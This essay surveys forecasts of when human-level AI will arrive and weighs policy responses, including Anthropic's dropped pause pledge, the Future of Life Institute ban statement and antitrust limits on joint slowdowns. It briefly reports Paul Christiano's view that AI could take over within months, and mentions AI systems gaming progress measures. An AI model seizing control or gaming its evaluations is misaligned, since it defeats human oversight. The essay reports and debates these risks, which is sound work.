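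In 2025 Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu put AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change too. In the same way, very intelligent AI would be only one of many things the economy needed for explosive growth.

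By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. He discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His date was at least five years earlier than the one he had given about a year and a half before, although "AGI" and "full automation" may not be the same milestone. He also no longer dismissed an intelligence explosion, and gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, which Patel summarises as about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

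Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens when AI systems do the research but the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses those resources more efficiently, and so produces still better AI. For an intelligence explosion, this loop has to continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo thinks it probably will, and that faster research will then fix current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of that.

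In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example of a loop five times too weak, suppose an improvement of size 1 leads to a further improvement of 0.2, which leads to one of 0.04, and so on. The total never exceeds 1.25. AI would still help improve AI, but the process would die out without continued human effort and investment.

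Naam stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden jump. In November he argued that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google supported him. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has released less detail than OpenAI. METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, so the strongest evidence against Naam may be in the data he doesn't have.

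### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel, who interviewed Karpathy and Erdil, was fairly sceptical himself and had argued for about a year and a half that current models are less useful than they seem because they can't learn on the job. At one point he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His forecast then shortened considerably in about three months. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

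A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

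He thinks AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of proofs is worth little to them if it brings no new ideas. AI companies mostly want methods that work, even if nobody knows why. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

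One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is in first choosing a measure of progress that a system can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also funded a study of the data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. He infers that AI could improve data in these ways without being an expert in every subject the data covers.

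AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can usually check a finished proof conclusively and with little computing power. Testing an idea for training AI means training a model, which takes more computing power, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Erdil's fixed supply of computing therefore matters more for AI research than for mathematics. In Epoch AI's October test, two models fell far short of a recent human training method. Patel may be right that such results will improve as quickly as mathematics did, but the progress in mathematics is not enough to establish that.

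Patel also cites figures from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, not how much faster their research goes.

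Other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, changed their predicted dates in the same month. thezvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. METR's report on Anthropic influenced many of these changes, including Patel's, so they don't count as several independent pieces of evidence. thezvi thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who believed what the companies were already saying about their pace.

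### Disagreements about facts and about words

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun (2024) | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| Karpathy (2025) | Agents that work like employees | About 2035 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all work, at human cost and on a large scale | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Narayanan (2026) | Work reorganised around AI | Decades |
| Erdil (2026) | Full automation | Median 2040 |
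| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask whether two people expect different events. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, and Erdil does not, so by 2028 one of them will look much better informed. Patel and Narayanan disagree less than their dates suggest, because AI could surpass every expert in 2030 while most companies are still organised as they are now.

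The economist Noah Smith uses stronger language than Patel. He argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that computers already far exceeded people at memory and calculation, and that AI has added most of the abilities computers lacked. He agrees that people are still better at some things. A sceptic who says superintelligence is decades away may expect the same events as Smith but use the word to mean a machine that is better than people at everything.

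Like Pachocki, Smith thinks AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. He points out that humans came to dominate other animals even though chimpanzees have better working memory.

Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people often reach very different conclusions even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations and have the same data.

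### When a long timeline deserves weight

A forecaster who says human-level AI is decades away should be able to name what will cause the delay. Erdil points to the limits of a feedback loop when the supply of computing is fixed, and Karpathy to the slow growth of reliability. Other people can measure both, but they have nothing to measure if a forecaster says only that real intelligence is more than pattern-matching.

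The cause given for a long timeline should also have consequences that appear soon. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Although he has a long timeline, these predictions could show that he is too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. They also partly answer Yudkowsky's two-year question, because they show roughly how far Erdil thinks AI will get. LeCun's predictions failed, but their failure let people learn that text had taught machines more than he thought.

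Finally, the forecaster should give a probability of being wrong, including the chance that the whole method is wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method is sound, and would otherwise give their milestone a 25% chance by 2043, near the middle of the judges' range. The reader's estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.9%. That is seven times their figure of 0.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the method is unsound.

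## What to do when the date is uncertain

Companies and governments have to decide how to prepare for human-level AI before anyone knows which forecast is right. Even if human-level AI is decades away, waiting is safe only if the preparation takes less time than that.

### A known arrival in thirty years

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. As TIME recounts, the aliens get an automatic reply saying "Humanity is currently out of office."

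Russell makes the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), using the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody knows how long it would take. He was answering Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

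As an invented example, suppose the asteroid is certain to arrive in 30 years, and a defence is equally likely to need 10, 20 or 40 years of work. If people start now, they have a two-in-three chance of finishing in time, but waiting 15 years reduces that to one in three.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI experts, and most of them thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the experts did not see it as a threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objects that this reasoning would imply that even Russell did not consider it a threat.

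Russell's comparisons to aliens and asteroids are a good answer to "it is far away", but they work only if the danger is real. They also leave out the option of not building superhuman AI, because aliens and asteroids arrive whatever people do.

### Lead times and the wrong kind of system

Many preparations for advanced AI are slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature, and that governments need years to pass laws and set up the administration to support people who lose their jobs. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models were dangerous in biology, but that more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

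The best argument for waiting is still that early research may be aimed at the wrong kind of system. Sarma and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people who know how to test AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums where governments can coordinate would all be useful whichever design prevails. Research on the inner workings of one design is a riskier investment.

Later researchers will also have better systems to study. Suppose the same work would be twice as effective if it began five years from now. Waiting is then better only if less than half of the chance of early arrival falls within those five years. Someone who prefers to wait should at least be able to say when each part of the work should start and how long it will take.

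### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to take a measure if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that AI arrives early, L is the expected loss if it does and nobody has prepared, r is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and c is what the measure costs. L is an average, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts as 100. The table shows how large p has to be when L is 100.

| Cost of the measure | If it prevents 20% of the loss | If it prevents 50% of the loss |
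|---|---|---|
| 1 | p above 5% | p above 2% |
| 4 | p above 20% | p above 8% |
| 15 | p above 75% | p above 30% |
| 25 | Never worth taking | p above 50% |

Low-cost preparation is justified even with little confidence about dates. A costly restriction requires much more confidence, unless it would prevent a larger share of the loss or the loss itself is larger. The 2026 expert panel gave AGI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. At that probability, a measure that prevents 20% of the loss is worth taking if it costs less than about 4% of the total loss.

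The chance that research targets the wrong kind of system lowers r. If there is an even chance that a design change will make some research useless, its r falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and a project costing 1 needs a p above 10% instead of 5%. This difference matters, but only a little for cheap projects.

The rule counts only what a measure achieves if AI arrives early. If a measure would prevent the same share of the same loss whenever AI arrived, p no longer matters, and the measure is worth taking if r × L exceeds c. Sarma and colleagues call such measures robust across scenarios. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy of this kind for the United States. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and does not try to slow AI down.

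A very early date can also make a measure less useful. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years. A short timeline is a reason to choose measures that can be ready quickly, and some slower ones may no longer be worth starting.

### Unequal costs

People often argue that governments should plan for an early date because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues present the case for and against this argument.

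If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments could regulate in a panic. If the transformation doesn't come until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have trained experts and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but it can use both in the meantime.

On the other hand, money spent on a speculative scenario can't go to present problems or to useful applications of AI. Premature or badly designed rules favour large established companies, which can afford to comply, over startups. They can also hold back open-source development and defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to give them too little weight.

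Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any expense, because a supporter can always point to a possible catastrophe. The rule has the same weakness. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, a measure that costs 15 and prevents 20% of the loss is worth taking at any p above 0.75%. Someone who counts human extinction as a practically unlimited loss can use the rule to justify any measure that might help.

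One safeguard is to examine r as closely as L. A restriction that lets a careless developer take the lead has a negative r, so a larger L makes it look worse. Another safeguard is to compare measures with each other, since money spent on a weak one can't be spent on a better one.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the first is considering the cost of testing facilities and expertise, while the second is mostly considering the cost of regulation. A government can accept both arguments by building its ability to test AI now and demanding more evidence before it restricts AI. Sarma and colleagues want the capabilities an AI has demonstrated to trigger security measures before companies release it. If AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research, they suggest rethinking any plan that assumes superhuman AI is far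 off. But they doubt that such tripwires will work automatically, since AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

### A ban until control is possible

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement doesn't mention a date, so people can sign it without believing that superintelligence is near. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In practice, though, it would be a ban until the conditions were met.

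If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on the finished system would do little harm for now, because nobody could build one anyway. The harm would depend on what the ban counts as the start of "development". To enforce it, governments would probably have to limit training or computing power well before anyone reached superintelligence. Those limits would also hold back useful AI, and they would last longer the further away superintelligence is.

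The institute's publicity relied on a short timeline more than was necessary to support the statement. The institute said in its press release that leading experts believed superintelligence was less than ten years away. Some do, but the expert panel's median date for AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, was 2050. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion.

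Few people at the leading companies signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them leaders. The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai did sign.

Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The case for the pause depends much more on a short timeline than the case for the ban does, because the pause's drawbacks would begin immediately.

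### Promises to pause

A company can also promise to stop if its AI reaches a stated level of danger. The company gives up nothing until then, so one that expects dangerous AI in 2060 can make this promise as easily as one that expects it in 2027.

Anthropic made a promise like this in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

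Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable government hackers, on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026).

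None of these reasons is that dangerous AI is far off. In terms of the rule, Anthropic is arguing that a pause by one company has a low or even negative r. That is plausible if its rivals are close behind and less careful. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies (quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026).

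Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

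Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold is also hard to apply, because METR could give only a wide range for how much research at Anthropic had sped up.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in the policy, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but that admitting this is better than quietly breaking them later. If both are right, the 2023 promise was always weaker than it looked.

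This history should worry anyone who plans to wait for clearer signs of danger. Anthropic had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher levels, the world would see the dangers and governments would coordinate. Two and a half years later, it reported that this was not happening by itself. It withdrew the promise as AI approached the levels where keeping it would have been a burden.

### The statement against Anthropic

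On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it abandoned its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

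Public documents support much of the first two charges. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The third charge concerns bills in California and New York, and Anthropic cites laws in both states as signs that policies like its own have influenced regulation. Even if all three charges are true, they don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. No company has a better grade for existential safety than Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index.

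Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The closest thing to an answer is its policy's argument that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. The statement's supporters reject that reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

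The signers clearly don't share a timeline. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell criticised in 2019 for arguing that society's culture of safety would take care of the risks from AI. The charge that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings holds no matter when superhuman AI arrives, but the urgency depends on the date. If self-improving AI were decades away, a race to build it would be much less dangerous.

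### Slowing down together

If a pause by one company does little, all of them could pause instead, and that coordination can matter more than the date. Suppose a year's pause costs 15 and the loss L is 100. If one company pauses alone and prevents 2% of the loss, the pause isn't worthwhile at any value of p. If all the companies pause for the same total cost and prevent 40%, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 37.5%.

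In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies, including itself, prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. Scientific American notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure would make a slowdown hard to monitor or enforce. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that such proposals let companies sound cautious without committing to anything.

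Support among staff is greater than the 2025 statement suggested. By July 28, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies. It lists 533 signers from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). The two statements differ, so the numbers aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind about a ban.

OpenAI's representatives said in September that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) also reports suspicions that the companies wanted to shape regulation and attract investors before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as AI in warfare. This distraction is one of the downsides that Sarma and colleagues say people underrate.

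An agreement might also be illegal, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit what they offer customers. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such a deal, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

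A company that thinks pausing alone would be useless and pausing jointly with competitors would be legally risky has reasons to do neither. A law that applied to every company would solve both problems within one country, but President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and a separate agreement would be needed to cover Chinese developers.

Clear guidance on what competitors may discuss with each other is worth seeking even if superhuman AI is unlikely to arrive early, because the guidance could take years to settle and would have little downside. A slowdown would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so the case for starting one now depends much more on superhuman AI arriving soon.
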